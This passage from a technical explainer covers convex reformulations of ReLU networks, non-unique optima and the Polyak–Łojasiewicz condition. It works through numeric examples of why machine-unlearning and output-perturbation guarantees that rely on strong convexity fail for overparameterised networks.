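| 100 | 2 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5 × 10²¹ |
| 50,000 | 3,072, as in CIFAR-10 | a number with about 5,000 digits |

Pilanci and Ergen suggest sampling the patterns at random, and report that this often works better than ordinary training. The smaller problem is still convex, but its solution may not be the best network overall. Convolutional networks are easier because r depends on the size of a filter, which may have only nine weights. *Implicit Convex Regularizers of CNN Architectures* (2020) covers convolutional networks with two and three layers. Tan and colleagues also list later convex versions of networks with polynomial activations, transformers with self-attention layers, and generative adversarial networks, which train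 two networks against each other.

Tan and colleagues describe the solutions of such problems as "(unique)" optima, but Pilanci and Ergen note that theirs may not be unique. Take two training inputs of length 1 at an angle of 120°, x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ ≈ (−0.5, 0.87). Both have target 1, and λ is 0.1. These two networks are both optimal:

| Network | Prediction at x₁ and x₂ | Total loss | Prediction at x₁ + x₂ |
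|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9·max(0, x₁ᵀx) + 0.9·max(0, x₂ᵀx) | 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.9 |
| 1.8·max(0, (x₁ + x₂)ᵀx) | 0.9 | 0.19 | 1.8 |

All optimal solutions must agree on the training inputs, because squared error is strictly convex in the predictions. They can disagree everywhere else.

The tie requires an angle of exactly 120°. If the angle is slightly larger, only the first network is optimal, and if it is slightly smaller, only the second is. In either case the optimal function is unique, but a tiny change to one training example can still double a prediction. The bound 2L/(λn) on how far a minimiser moves therefore fails, and so do the deletion certificates and output perturbation that use it. All three need strong convexity, which the unsquared lengths in the penalty do not provide.

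Adding squared lengths to the penalty would make the convex problem strongly convex, but the problem would no longer match ordinary weight decay. The gradient test for being near an optimum would also need to change, because the gradient can be nonzero at an optimum on the boundary of the constraint set.

### The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition

The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition from the stability bounds, ½‖∇F(w)‖² ≥ μ(F(w) − F*), allows many minimisers. For a β-smooth loss, a gradient step of size 1/β lowers F by at least ‖∇F(w)‖²/(2β). Under the PL condition, this decrease is at least μ/β times the excess loss F(w) − F*, so the excess shrinks by at least a constant factor at every step, as it does under strong convexity.

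Having more parameters than examples makes this condition easier to satisfy. For a network with one output and average loss (1/2n)Σ(f(xᵢ; w) − yᵢ)², the condition holds wherever

μ ≤ (smallest eigenvalue of JJᵀ)/n

where J is now the matrix of gradients at w. JJᵀ has one row per training example, so it can be invertible only if there are at least as many parameters as examples. At a perfect fit, the Hessian is JᵀJ/n, which has one row per parameter. If there are more parameters than examples, it must have flat directions. The extra parameters that rule out strong convexity are therefore what make the PL condition possible here.

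The table shows what becomes of the earlier bounds if the loss satisfies the condition on every dataset, with the same μ.

| Result for a strongly convex loss | Result under the PL condition |
|---|---|
| A model whose gradient has length g is within g/λ of the minimiser | It is within g/μ of some minimiser |
| Changing one example moves the minimiser by at most 2L/(λn) | Every old minimiser has a new one within 2L/(μn) |
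| A few gradient steps from the old model bring it close to the retrained one | They bring it close to some minimiser, which may be far from the retrained model |
| Noise scaled to 2L/(λn) hides the changed example | There is no such guarantee, because two runs can end at distant minimisers |

The loss (a + b − t)²/2, with parameters a and b and t the mean of the targets, satisfies the condition with μ = 2, and its minimisers form the line a + b = t. If the trained model is (0.5, 0.5) and deleting a record lowers t from 1 to 0.9, continuing training from the old model moves it to (0.45, 0.45). Retraining from (10, 0) ends at (5.45, −4.55), about 7.1 away, although both models make the same predictions. Noise scaled to the shift from 0.5 to 0.45 in each parameter would be too small to make these two models hard to tell apart.

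The average stability bound of Charles and Papailiopoulos still holds for deep networks because it concerns the loss rather than the weights. If a company had to prove that it had trained a network, a small gradient would rule out an untrained one, but the company could still choose among the minimisers.

The condition requires no change to the model, so it doesn't reduce accuracy or limit the model's size. But to use it in a certificate, a company would have to prove a lower bound on μ at every point that training could reach, for every dataset the guarantee covers. The earlier network with loss (ab − 1)²/2 already fails this requirement near the origin.
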